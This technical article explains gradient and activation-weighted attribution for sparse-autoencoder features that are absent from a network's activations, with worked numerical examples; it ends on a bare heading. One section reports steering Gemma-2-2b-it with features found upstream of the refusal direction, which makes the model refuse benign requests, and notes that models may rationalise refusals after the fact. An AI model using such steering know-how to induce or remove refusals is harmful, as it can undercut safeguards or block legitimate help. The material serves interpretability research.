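# Gradient and activation-weighted attribution for features absent from a neural network's activations

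## Absent features and the two questions an attribution can answer

Attribution methods score each part of a neural network, or of its input, by its effect on a particular output. The part may be a pixel, a word, or an intermediate value the network computes. Research on attribution to inputs, training data and internal components developed separately, but in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) find the same few techniques in all three: changing something and rerunning the network, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation.

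Two of the simplest scores for a network's internal features use the gradient. The gradient score is the rate at which the output changes as a feature's strength rises. The activation-weighted score multiplies that rate by the feature's current strength, so it is zero for every feature that is off. The appropriate score depends on what one wants to know about the feature.

### Activations, features and the metric

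A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, and a single neuron seldom has one clear meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, inspected 50 random neurons and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The study starts from the hypothesis that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to each other. Such a direction is called a feature, and its strength on a given input is the feature's activation.

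To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, the SAE computes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds when it is on. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses the decoder direction as the handle for intervening on a feature, which is now standard practice. The other half of the SAE, the encoder, works out each fᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Feature activations are therefore never negative, as *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) notes in its own account of SAEs. Training penalises large feature activations along with poor reconstruction,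 and the penalty drives most of them to exactly zero.

"Most" is an understatement. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Even in the smallest dictionary, more than 99.97% of the features were absent at any typical point in a text. Some were absent everywhere: about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, and 65% in the largest, did not come on once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The others are off here and on elsewhere, and these are the ones that an attribution method has to do something about. (The sum is also only an approximation. In that study it accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so part of what the network computes may lie outside every feature.)

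Any attribution also needs a metric, the single number to explain. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. A common metric is the difference between two logits. For the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) subtracts the logit of "golf" from the logit of "basketball", so that the effects of features promoting every sport equally cancel out.

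Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. They object to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. An absent feature that would raise the logit of a nearly certain answer would therefore seem unimportant, because the probability would barely change. The logit difference rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down, so they advise looking at the two logits separately as well. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that lower it.

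The gradient of the metric gives, for each activation, the rate at which the metric would change if that activation rose very slightly while the others stayed fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe gradients as measuring the effect of infinitesimal changes, but switching a feature on is a larger change.

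### Measuring an effect by intervention

The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to change its activation, rerun the rest of the network and read off the metric. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes ablation, patching and steering this way. Each adds some multiple of the feature's decoder direction d to the network's activations. Here z is the feature's current activation, and d is scaled to length one.

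| Intervention | What happens to the feature | Vector added | Vector added if the feature is absent (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Goes to zero | −z·d | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | Goes to an average value r | (r − z)·d | r·d |
| Activation patching | Goes to z′, its value on another input | (z′ − z)·d | z′·d |
| Steering | Rises by a chosen amount ε | ε·d | ε·d |

Zero ablation doesn't change an absent feature, so a study that ranks features by the effect of zeroing them will miss it, however large the effect of turning it on. Mean ablation does change an absent feature, and Heimersheim and Nanda call it slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning for an activation. That argument seems right for neurons but is weaker for SAE features, because the encoder produces exact zeros and zero means the feature is off.

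Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a second prompt, rather than with a fixed value. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value. The researcher measures how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change, then repeats the run for each other component of interest. Both prompts ask in English for the location of a landmark, so patching components that deal only with the language or the form of the question has no effect. If the network has a feature for the Louvre that is absent on the Colosseum prompt, patching can add it at the strength it has on the Louvre prompt. This tests the effect of the feature's absence, which zero ablation cannot do.

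Steering needs no second prompt, but it does require choosing how strongly to activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues clamped features, fixing their activations at a chosen value throughout a run. When they clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge, in a conversation where the feature would otherwise have been off. This is good evidence that the feature's direction is related to the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at its normal strengths.

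The size of an intervention's change to the activations is a poor guide to its effect on the metric. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Google's Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When Guo and colleagues ablated the feature that a statistical screening method had ranked first for the task, the probability barely changed. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

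Anthropic's researchers point out that intervening on 1,000 neurons one at a time takes 1,000 runs, and a dictionary may hold tens of millions of features, nearly all of them off. Switching on each one to see what happens is impractical, so it makes sense to use the gradient as a first filter.

### Three cases of absence

Knowing that a feature is absent does not tell us whether its absence affects the model's output, or in which direction. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to errors in computer code, such as misspelt variable names, division by zero and invalid arguments. The feature is off on a short, correct Python function that adds two numbers. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on the same code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist.

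If the metric is the logit of an error message minus the logit of the correct answer, and the code-error feature is off, turning the feature on would raise the metric. If the subtraction is reversed, so that the metric favours the correct answer, turning on the same feature on the same prompt would lower the metric, so the feature's absence supports the correct answer. The network is the same in both cases, so whether an absent feature counts as missing support or missing opposition depends on which output is being explained.

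Missing opposition is the harder of the two to use in an explanation, because many features would have changed the answer if they had been active, including features for topics unrelated to the prompt. Citing the absence of one of them as a reason for the answer presumably requires some evidence that it might have been active, such as a similar prompt where it is.

In the remaining case, suppression, something in the input would activate the feature, but other active features keep it off. Ablating those features turns it on. The code-error feature, by contrast, is off on correct code because, as far as anyone can tell, nothing in the code would activate it. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) with a pattern similar to suppression, which take up a task only after researchers disable the head that normally does it. A suppressed feature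 may raise or lower the metric once it is on, so suppression can occur in either of the other two cases. Detecting it requires tracing effects from feature to feature as well as from feature to metric. Encoded absence is a different phenomenon, in which a neuron or output is higher because a concept is missing from the input, so an active quantity represents the absence.

### Sensitivity and contribution

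Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of attribution. Local attribution describes how the output responds to very small changes around the actual input. Global attribution describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, a reference value such as zero. Plainer names for local and global attribution are "sensitivity" and "contribution".

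Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, which produce a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose x₂, which returns $10 per dollar against $1.05 for x₁. These returns are the sensitivities, and in this model they do not depend on how much is already invested. The order reverses when we measure how much each investment contributed to the final capital. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂. (Ancona and colleagues print $1,000 for the contribution of x₂, evidently a slip, since their total requires $10,000.)

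Their example has no absent features, but a third investment, x₃, can serve as one. Suppose x₃ returns 20 per dollar and holds no money. Its sensitivity is 20, the highest of the three, but it contributes nothing to the $115,000, and would still contribute nothing if it returned 2,000 per dollar. This is because a contribution measures the effect of the difference between the actual amount and the baseline, and for x₃ both are zero.

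A different baseline can give x₃ a nonzero contribution. If investors typically hold $5,000 of it, this investor's capital is $100,000 lower than it would have been with a typical holding. That is a sensible statement about an absence, but the figure depends on the choice of $5,000, which has to be defended. Of the two measures, only sensitivity has an obvious value for a feature that is off, because it can be computed at zero without choosing a baseline.

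An absent feature can have nonzero sensitivity even though it sits below the encoder's threshold, where a small change in the network's activations leaves it at zero. Sensitivity here measures how the rest of the network would respond to a little more of the feature's decoder direction, whatever the source of the increase. Guo and colleagues likewise observe that, in their setup, the encoder's threshold affects the size of an edit but not the gradient of the output.

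Ancona and colleagues add that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. Yet their own linear example ranks the investments in opposite orders for the two tasks. Linearity guarantees that the slope is the same everywhere, so the slope times the distance from the baseline gives the contribution exactly. In a nonlinear network, the slope at zero may be very different from the slope at full strength, so a feature's sensitivity at zero may poorly predict its effect when it becomes active.

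Later work has kept the distinction and mostly strengthened the warning. Yasin and colleagues (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, accept that gradients give sensitivity by definition, but report experiments in which gradients do not necessarily find the features that matter to a prediction. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) similarly separates gradients, which measure local sensitivity, from methods that divide a prediction into contributions. These comparisons depend on what it means for a feature to matter, and Wang and colleagues concede that importance has no rigorous definition. They note that researchers generally remove a feature and measure how far the prediction drops. Removing an absent feature changes nothing, so an absent feature cannot count as important by this test. Wang and colleagues also treat attribution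 as separate from counterfactual explanation, the search for small changes to an input that might alter the prediction. A high sensitivity for an absent feature is arguably closer to a counterfactual explanation than to an attribution.

### A numerical example

A small invented network makes the differences easy to check. Five features, p, q, r, s and t, feed a metric m:

m = 2p + min(q, 3) + 3r + max(0, 2s − 5) − 2t

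Each unit of p adds 2 to the metric m, each unit of r adds 3, and each unit of t subtracts 2. Feature q adds 1 per unit until its activation reaches 3, and any further increase has no effect. Feature s has no effect until its activation passes 2.5, then adds 2 per additional unit. On the prompt under study, p = 2, q = 4, and r, s and t are zero, so m = 4 + 3 = 7. On other prompts where they are active, r, s and t typically reach 2, 5 and 3, respectively.

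Working out m again after each change gives the true effects:

| Feature | Activation on the prompt | Change made | New value of m | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | Remove it | 3 | −4 |
| q | 4 | Remove it | 4 | −3 |
| r | 0 | Switch on at 2 | 13 | +6 |
| s | 0 | Switch on at 5 | 12 | +5 |
| t | 0 | Switch on at 3 | 1 | −6 |

Features r, s and t are off. Turning on r or s would raise the metric, and turning on t would lower it, so the absence of t helps keep the metric at its present value of 7. Turning on any of the three would change the metric more than removing p or q does. Setting them to zero changes nothing because they are already zero.

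Removing p and q together takes the metric from 7 to 0. One requirement that Wang and colleagues list for attributions is that scores add up to the metric's rise from an all-zero baseline. Here p and q account for the whole rise, so r, s and t must each score zero unless their scores cancel out. Another requirement is that a feature should get a non-zero score if modifying it changes the prediction. Read literally, this means r, s and t should get non-zero scores too.

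The example is simpler than a real network in one respect, because its terms add, so the effect of one feature never depends on another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits that produce an effect only when two components are both on, so switching on either one alone would have no effect. The formula also doesn't explain why r, s and t are zero. Modeling one of them as a suppressed feature requires another rule that makes its activation depend on the activations of the features that suppress it.

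## The gradient score: which features would change the output if switched on

The gradient score estimates the effect of switching on each absent feature, using one forward pass and one backward pass instead of a separate run of the network for each feature. This works because each feature is a direction, and the backward pass shows how the metric responds to a small step in any direction.

### One backward pass, one score per feature

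Let x be the network's activations at a chosen layer and token. The forward pass computes x and then the metric m. The backward pass runs from m back to the chosen layer and computes the gradient g, which has one entry for each entry of x.

Switching on feature i at a small strength ε adds ε·dᵢ to x, where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. This moves many entries of x at once, but for a small step their effects on m simply add up:

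m(x + ε·dᵢ) ≈ m(x) + ε·(g · dᵢ)

The gradient score of feature i is the dot product g · dᵢ, which multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of dᵢ and sums the results.

Suppose x has three entries, the gradient is g = (1, −2, 0.5), and an absent feature has decoder direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The feature's score is g · d = 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1, so adding 0.1 of the feature should raise the metric by about 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the feature's current activation.

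OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use the same step in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to trace a model's bad answers to features. They typically work with a dictionary of 2 million features, and they consider that a separate run for each one would take too much compute. Two million dot products with the same gradient can be computed as a single matrix multiplication.

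The gradient g accounts for every path from the chosen layer to the metric, including paths through later layers and later tokens. The decoder directions stay fixed, but g changes with the prompt, so an absent feature can score highly on one prompt and close to zero on another.

### Why the encoder's threshold does not block the score

An absent feature can have a non-zero gradient score even though a small change in x would leave the feature at zero, because the score uses the SAE's decoder but not its encoder.

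The encoder computes fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's list of weights and cᵢ a constant. If the sum inside the brackets is −1.3, a nudge to x might bring it to −1.29, and fᵢ stays at zero. Any derivative that passes through this step is therefore zero for every absent feature. The decoder has no such threshold. It gives

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + e

where e is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If we hold e fixed and raise fᵢ by hand, x moves along dᵢ at the same rate whether fᵢ started at 0 or at 5. The gradient score is the derivative of the metric with respect to what the feature writes into the activations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say they leave out the encoder for simplicity, but for absent features this choice decides whether there is a score at all.

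The network normally runs without an SAE inside it, so the SAE must be added to the computation before automatic differentiation can give gradients for its features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) replaces x with the decoder's sum plus e, which leaves the value of x unchanged. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) instead replaces x with x + x̂ − sg(x̂), where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and "sg" means that a quantity is treated as a constant during differentiation. The two copies of x̂ cancel in the forward pass, so the network's output is unchanged. In the backward pass, only the first copy passes gradients, which reach the features through their decoder directions.

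A researcher who takes the derivative with respect to the encoder's sum, before the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, will get exactly zero for every absent feature. This mistake is easy to make, and the result would look like evidence that absent features don't matter.

Both studies then multiply the gradient by the difference in activation between two inputs, which removes most absent features again. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 425,984 features across 26 layers, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 receive a non-zero score on any one example. The multiplication sets the other scores to zero, whatever the features' gradients.

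Because the score leaves out the encoder, it does not show whether anything in the text could switch the feature on, or how far the feature is below its threshold. A researcher can get that distance separately from the encoder's sum. The problem is worse for the SAEs in that study, which use an activation rule called JumpReLU. Each feature has its own learned threshold, and its activation is zero when the encoder's sum is below the threshold and equal to the sum when it is above. The gradient at zero therefore describes the effect of activations between zero and the threshold, which never occur.

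### Scaling by typical strength

The gradient score is a rate per unit of activation, and a unit means different things for different features. If we double the length of one decoder direction and halve that feature's activations, the SAE's output stays the same but the feature's gradient score doubles. Setting every decoder direction to length one removes this arbitrariness, but real differences in scale remain, since one feature may typically activate at a strength of 2 and another at 50.

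Multiplying by typical strength deals with both problems:

scaled score = Tᵢ · (g · dᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the strength that feature i usually reaches when it is on. The result estimates how far the metric would move if the feature came on at that strength, in the metric's own units, and rewriting the dictionary does not affect it. The same number with its sign reversed comes out of an activation-weighted score that takes the typical strength as its baseline.

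Tᵢ should be the feature's average activation over the tokens where it is on. An average over all tokens would be close to zero for nearly every feature and would rank rare features at the bottom just because they are rare. The highest recorded activation is another option, but it describes an extreme case.

The scaling can change a ranking a lot if a feature's gradient is only weakly related to its strength. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by gradient alone. That ranking's correlation with the features' average activation was only 0.07.

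In the invented network of the previous section, the metric was m = 2p + min(q, 3) + 3r + max(0, 2s − 5) − 2t. With p = 2, q = 4 and the other features off, the gradients for p, q, r, s and t are 2, 0, 3, 0 and −2. (Feature q scores zero because it is past its ceiling.) The three absent features compare as follows:

| Absent feature | Gradient score | Typical strength | Scaled score | True effect of switching it on |
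|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 3 | 2 | 6 | +6 |
| s | 0 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| t | −2 | 3 | −6 | −6 |

The unscaled score ranks r above t, although their effects are equal in size. After scaling, the scores for r and t match the true effects exactly, because the metric is linear in both. The score misses s completely, with or without scaling, because the metric's slope with respect to s is zero until s passes 2.5, and multiplying zero by any typical strength still gives zero.

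Real networks have many curves of this kind. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that a gradient is a poor guide on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. At an input of −5, the standard sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, has a slope of about 0.0066. Based on that slope, a feature that adds 5 to the input would raise the output by about 0.03. It actually raises the output from 0.007 to 0.5, an increase of about 0.49.

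The estimate can also be too large. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, used gradients to predict the effect of changing individual neurons in Gemma-2-2B. The predictions matched the measurements when the intervention changed few neurons but were too large when it changed many. For one neuron, even the direction of the effect could reverse. Raising its activation by 0.25 to 2 slightly favoured "Austin" over "the" as the next word, but a large change in either direction sharply reduced that advantage. These neurons were already active, so the results show how effects can vary with the size of a change but are not specific to absent features.

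### Tokens, length and sign

The network has a separate gradient at each token of the prompt, so a feature can be scored at each token to show where switching it on would matter. Summing a feature's scores over the prompt estimates the effect of adding it at every token with the same strength. That is the right estimate for a researcher who plans to steer this way, but SAE features are usually active at only a few tokens. Positive and negative scores can also cancel in the sum, hiding a feature that would have a large effect at one token.

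Some researchers use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of g and dᵢ. At a single token, g is the same for every feature, so if all decoder directions have length one, the cosine and the dot product give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when we sum over tokens, because cosines give every token equal weight, while dot products give more weight to tokens where the gradient is larger. Because the cosine ignores the size of the gradient, a prompt on which no small change has much effect on the metric can still produce high cosines.

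The sign of an absent feature's score indicates whether switching the feature on would support or oppose the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing take the gradient of the model's loss on a given answer, so in their work a strongly negative gradient marks a feature that would make the answer more likely.

The handling of signs matters more when gradients are averaged over many inputs. Tiwari and colleagues average the absolute values of the gradients, so a feature that raises the metric on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half gets a high score. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses gradient scores to choose training data for language models, keeps the signs when it averages over the tokens of a response and over several responses to the same problem. A feature's positive and negative gradients would cancel in that average.

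The order of operations visibly affected Tiwari and colleagues' results. Their metric was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", on factual statements that the model had been instructed to answer wrongly. When they ablated increasingly large sets of features from the top of their rankings, the share of answers that flipped rose until the set held about 96 features, then fell. They attribute the fall to lower-ranked features that moved the metric the opposite way. A ranking that kept the scores' signs could have listed those features separately.

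### Features upstream of refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025) is the clearest application of the gradient score to features that are probably absent. This short study, which began as a two-week sprint in the MATS research training programme, examines what determines whether a chat model refuses a request.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in a range of open chat models. Removing the direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The later study takes this direction as given and examines which features in earlier layers cause the model to produce it.

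The model is Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. The metric R is the strength of the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt template. The researchers run the model on a prompt, compute the gradient of R with respect to the activations x at layer 5, and score every SAE feature at that layer by

RGᵢ = dᵢ · ∇ₓR

which is the gradient score with R as the metric. They sum it over the prompt's tokens and do not multiply by the features' activations or typical strengths.

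The three prompts, written by hand, are innocent requests that lie close to the border of refusal. One asks for a strategy for hugging a person, one asks how to run a wet lab experiment on a new bacterium, and one asks how to get a client to pay for a service. Gemma answers all three.

To test the highest-scoring features, the researchers steered the model, adding one feature's decoder direction at layer 5. They usually added it at the feature's highest recorded activation, and only at the tokens of the prompt, so that steering did not act directly on the words of the answer. They report answers for three of the top five features on each prompt:

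| Prompt | Five highest-scoring features | Answer after steering with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging | Sexual content; sexual violence; domination; "pursue"; military attack | Sexual content: declines to write explicit material. Sexual violence: declines to plan a harmful hug. Domination: calls a hug without consent assault |
| Wet lab | Death; infectious disease; medicine; complex causes and effects; apocalypse | Death: warns of infection and death. Infectious disease: warns of a dangerous pathogen. Apocalypse: denies that anyone can create a pandemic bacterium |
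| Payment | Dangerous; scam; hiding; signs of poor quality; fake | Scam: declines to explain scams. Hiding: declines to help conceal money. Fake: declines to explain scams |

The model refused or objected in all nine cases, and its reasons usually matched the feature. Steering with the refusal direction at a strength of 30 also produced refusals, but they had no comparable theme. The apocalypse feature needed 1.5 times its highest recorded activation, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

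Features for social gestures, farewells, receiving visitors, notifications in computer programs, and greetings ranked lowest for the hugging prompt. Their gradients imply that strengthening any of them would push the model further from refusal. Most fit a friendly reading of the request. The study reports no steering results for them.

The researchers also measured R directly on the hugging prompt while they varied the steering strength. The top three features had a large effect on R, and randomly chosen features had a smaller one. The effect of the top three peaked at strengths of about 10 to 30, near the highest activations these features reach on other texts. Steering beyond the peak reduced the amount of the refusal direction. The gradient predicts that the effect keeps increasing linearly, so here it was good enough to pick out features but could not have predicted the size of their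 effect at high strengths.

That comparison rules out the possibility that any feature would have the same effect at such strengths, but it doesn't show that the top features are specific to the prompt. A stricter test would be to steer the hugging prompt with the scam feature, which also suggests something harmful but has little to do with hugging.

The study also does not list the features' activations on the three prompts, and the score does not include them. The features for scams and sexual violence are probably off on these texts, but the feature for social gestures may well be on when the text is about hugging. The lists therefore probably mix absent and active features, which readers can tell apart only by their labels.

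Some of the labels are doubtful. The researchers took them from automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and noted that the feature labelled "complex causes and effects" is hard to interpret. A reader of the study who looked through that feature's examples thought it responds to complicated processes that end very badly, which would explain why it promotes refusal.

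The same reader questioned how much the text of a refusal can tell us, because a model may decide to refuse first and then make up a justification. The researchers agreed that models do this, but replied that in this case the stated reasons match the features they had added. That is true, and it seems the best evidence that the features act on the model's reading of the prompt. It is less clear that the model originally complied because these features were absent, since switching on many other absent features could also have led to a refusal.

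When asked how selective they had been, the researchers called the three prompts "very cherry-picked". They think the method works when a small nudge towards some concept is enough to flip the model from answering to refusing, and that even then it is sensitive to phrasing. When the model is not close to flipping, they don't expect the top features to make much sense. They also suspect that on prompts the model already refuses, R is near its maximum and the gradient carries little information. This is the plateau problem again, and it limits the method to prompts where the model is close to switching between answering and refusing. They suggest that a large gradient might itself identify such prompts, but they did not test this.

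Two of their other choices may also affect the results. They picked layer 5 arbitrarily from the layers that were neither too early nor too close to layer 15, and they admit that summing over tokens may hide effects at individual words. The metric also depends on the assumption that one direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes this and looks for features shared by different categories of refusal and features specific to one category. If some kinds of refusal use other directions, the gradient of R will miss the features that cause those refusals.

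### What other gradient rankings have tested

The OpenAI researchers describe the gradient as a way to find features that could cause an answer, rather than those that did, and recommend it for choosing features to steer with. They cite Qin and colleagues (2025) as an example. They did not test this advice in their own experiments, which compare activation-weighted scores with differences in activation and include no ranking by gradient alone.

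Tiwari and colleagues rank features by gradient alone, though their main interest is in linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. They compared the features most closely aligned with a truth probe to those with the largest gradients, and only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped about 1%. A large gradient therefore helped to distinguish features the model uses from features that only the probe uses.

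This result supports the gradient score only for active features, because ablating an absent feature changes nothing, even if switching it on would have a large effect. Steering would have tested any absent features among those with the largest gradients. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) avoids this mismatch by using gradients to rank only the features that are already active.

Broader evidence suggests that gradients are good at finding ways to change an output. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared several ways of building a direction for a chosen concept, across 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions built from gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour, while those built from activations were best at detecting the concept.

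Their setup suggests why. To build a direction for gender, they take a text in which the next word could be "she" or "he". The activations before that word are the same for both candidates, but the gradients differ because the candidate word is part of the quantity being differentiated. In the same way, a gradient can point towards a concept that is not yet present in the activations.

This is indirect evidence for ranking SAE features, though, because Drechsel and Herbold build new directions from gradients, whereas the gradient score ranks directions already in a dictionary. In their comparison, features from existing SAEs were far less effective for intervention than directions built from gradients. The feature with the highest gradient score may therefore be the best direction in the dictionary but much worse than one outside it.

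To choose features for steering, researchers can also skip the gradient and amplify features directly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selects features by how much amplifying each one changes the model's next-token probabilities. The authors adopted this test after finding only a weak rank correlation, about 0.3, between how interpretable an SAE is and how useful it is for steering. Amplifying features one at a time is much slower than a single backward pass. But if the amplification takes a feature like s past its threshold, this test can find it, while a gradient-based shortlist would miss it.

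## Activation-weighted scores: which active features produced the output

The gradient score ranks features by how much they could change the metric, whether they are on or off. To explain why the network gave a particular answer, a researcher also needs to know which features were on and how strongly. The activation-weighted score also accounts for each feature's activation, and estimates how far the metric would fall if the researcher ablated the feature.

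### Gradient times activation as an estimate of ablation

Let z be the activation of a feature with decoder direction d. Zero ablation subtracts z·d from the network's activations x, so the feature's effect on the metric is

m(x) − m(x − z·d)

This is positive when the feature supports the metric. If we treat the whole ablation as a small step along d, the gradient g gives m(x − z·d) ≈ m(x) − z·(g · d), and so

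m(x) − m(x − z·d) ≈ z·(g · d)

The right-hand side is the activation-weighted score. A feature with a gradient score of 1 and an activation of 3 scores 3, so removing it should lower the metric by about 3. If the feature is active at several tokens, the sum of its scores at those tokens estimates the effect of removing it from all of them.

Unlike the gradient score, the product needs no scaling by typical strength, because rewriting the dictionary changes its two factors in opposite proportions.

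The formula assumes that the slope at the feature's present strength holds down to zero. In the invented network, m = 2p + min(q, 3) + 3r + max(0, 2s − 5) − 2t, with p = 2, q = 4 and the other features off. Feature p has a gradient of 2 and an activation of 2, so it scores 4, which is how far the metric falls when p is removed. Feature q is above 3, where increasing it no longer changes the metric, so its gradient and score are 0, although removing it lowers the metric by 3. The scores of all five features add up to 4, while the metric is 7. Replacing q's gradient with its average between zero and the present activation would recover the missing 3.

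The score depends on where one takes the gradient. *Beyond Input Activations* derives the score by expanding the output around the network with the feature already ablated. Read literally, that derivation requires the gradient at zero, which would take a separate pass for each feature. The method instead uses the gradient at the actual activations, because one pass computes it for every feature. The two gradients are equal if the network is linear. For q, the gradient at zero is 1, which gives a score of 4 (too high), and the gradient at the actual value gives a score of 0 (too low).

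Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, change how the gradient is computed. They replace each nonlinear step in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a linear one that has the same value on the current input. For example, where the model multiplies a number u by its sigmoid, σ(u), they hold σ(u) fixed when they compute the gradient. The gradient is then the slope of a straight line from the origin to the function's current value, so it doesn't vanish where the function is flat. At q = 4, the same method replaces min(q, 3) with 0.75q, which gives the correct score of 0.75 × 4 = 3.

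On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons chosen this way reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Those scores used a second prompt as the baseline. When no suitable second prompt exists, Arora and colleagues multiply the modified gradient by the activation itself, so an absent feature again scores zero, whatever its gradient.

The ordinary gradient usually predicts the direction of an ablation's effect. Guo and colleagues ablated single SAE features in four language models. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe was right in only 17–35%, but the comparison favors the gradient. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong.

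They also used the scores to choose sets of up to ten features per task. On new prompts, ablating these sets changed the output more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. This is good evidence that the scores identify active features whose removal changes the output.

### Missingness

For an absent feature, the formula is exact. Ablation subtracts nothing, the metric stays where it is, and both sides are zero.

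Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, make a zero score for missing features a formal requirement. They consider methods that explain a prediction as a constant plus one score per feature, and they list three properties that the scores should have:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
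- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

They prove that only one set of scores, the Shapley values, has all three properties. Shapley values come from game theory, and each one averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added.

Missingness requires φᵢ = 0 whenever x′ᵢ = 0, where φᵢ is the score of feature i. The marker x′ᵢ equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and is distinct from the feature's value. A separate rule turns the markers into an actual input. In one method that Lundberg and Lee discuss, this rule gives a missing word a count of zero but gives a missing image patch the average colour of its neighbours. Missingness therefore forces an inactive SAE feature's score to zero only if we treat an activation of zero as meaning the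 feature is missing.

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) includes that decision in the definition. If a method has no reference input, features with a value of zero must score zero. If it has one, features equal to their reference value must score zero. Gradient times activation satisfies this definition, but the gradient score does not, because the absent feature r in the invented network has a gradient score of 3.

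Ancona and colleagues point out that any baseline has to be a value the feature could take, so the same number can stand for missing information or for a genuine observation. A black pixel, for instance, may be part of a picture of the night sky. Zero is less arbitrary for SAE features than for pixels, but a feature being off can still be informative. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is off on a correct function, which is relevant to why the model doesn't report an error.

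Whether missingness is a sensible requirement depends on the question. It is sensible when a researcher wants to divide a metric of 7 among the features that produced it, compared with a network in which none of them was on. An absent feature is off in both cases, so it contributes nothing to the difference and should get a score of zero. The requirement also keeps the explanation short, since absent features would otherwise fill the list with things the text is not about.

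The same rule makes the score miss relevant features when a researcher wants to know why the network did not give a different answer. Suppose a model helps with a dangerous request because a feature for danger did not activate. The activation-weighted score can identify the features that promoted helping, but the danger feature scores zero however strongly it would have promoted refusal. The refusal study in the previous section could find such features because it left the activation out of its score.

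### Absence at one token and on most prompts

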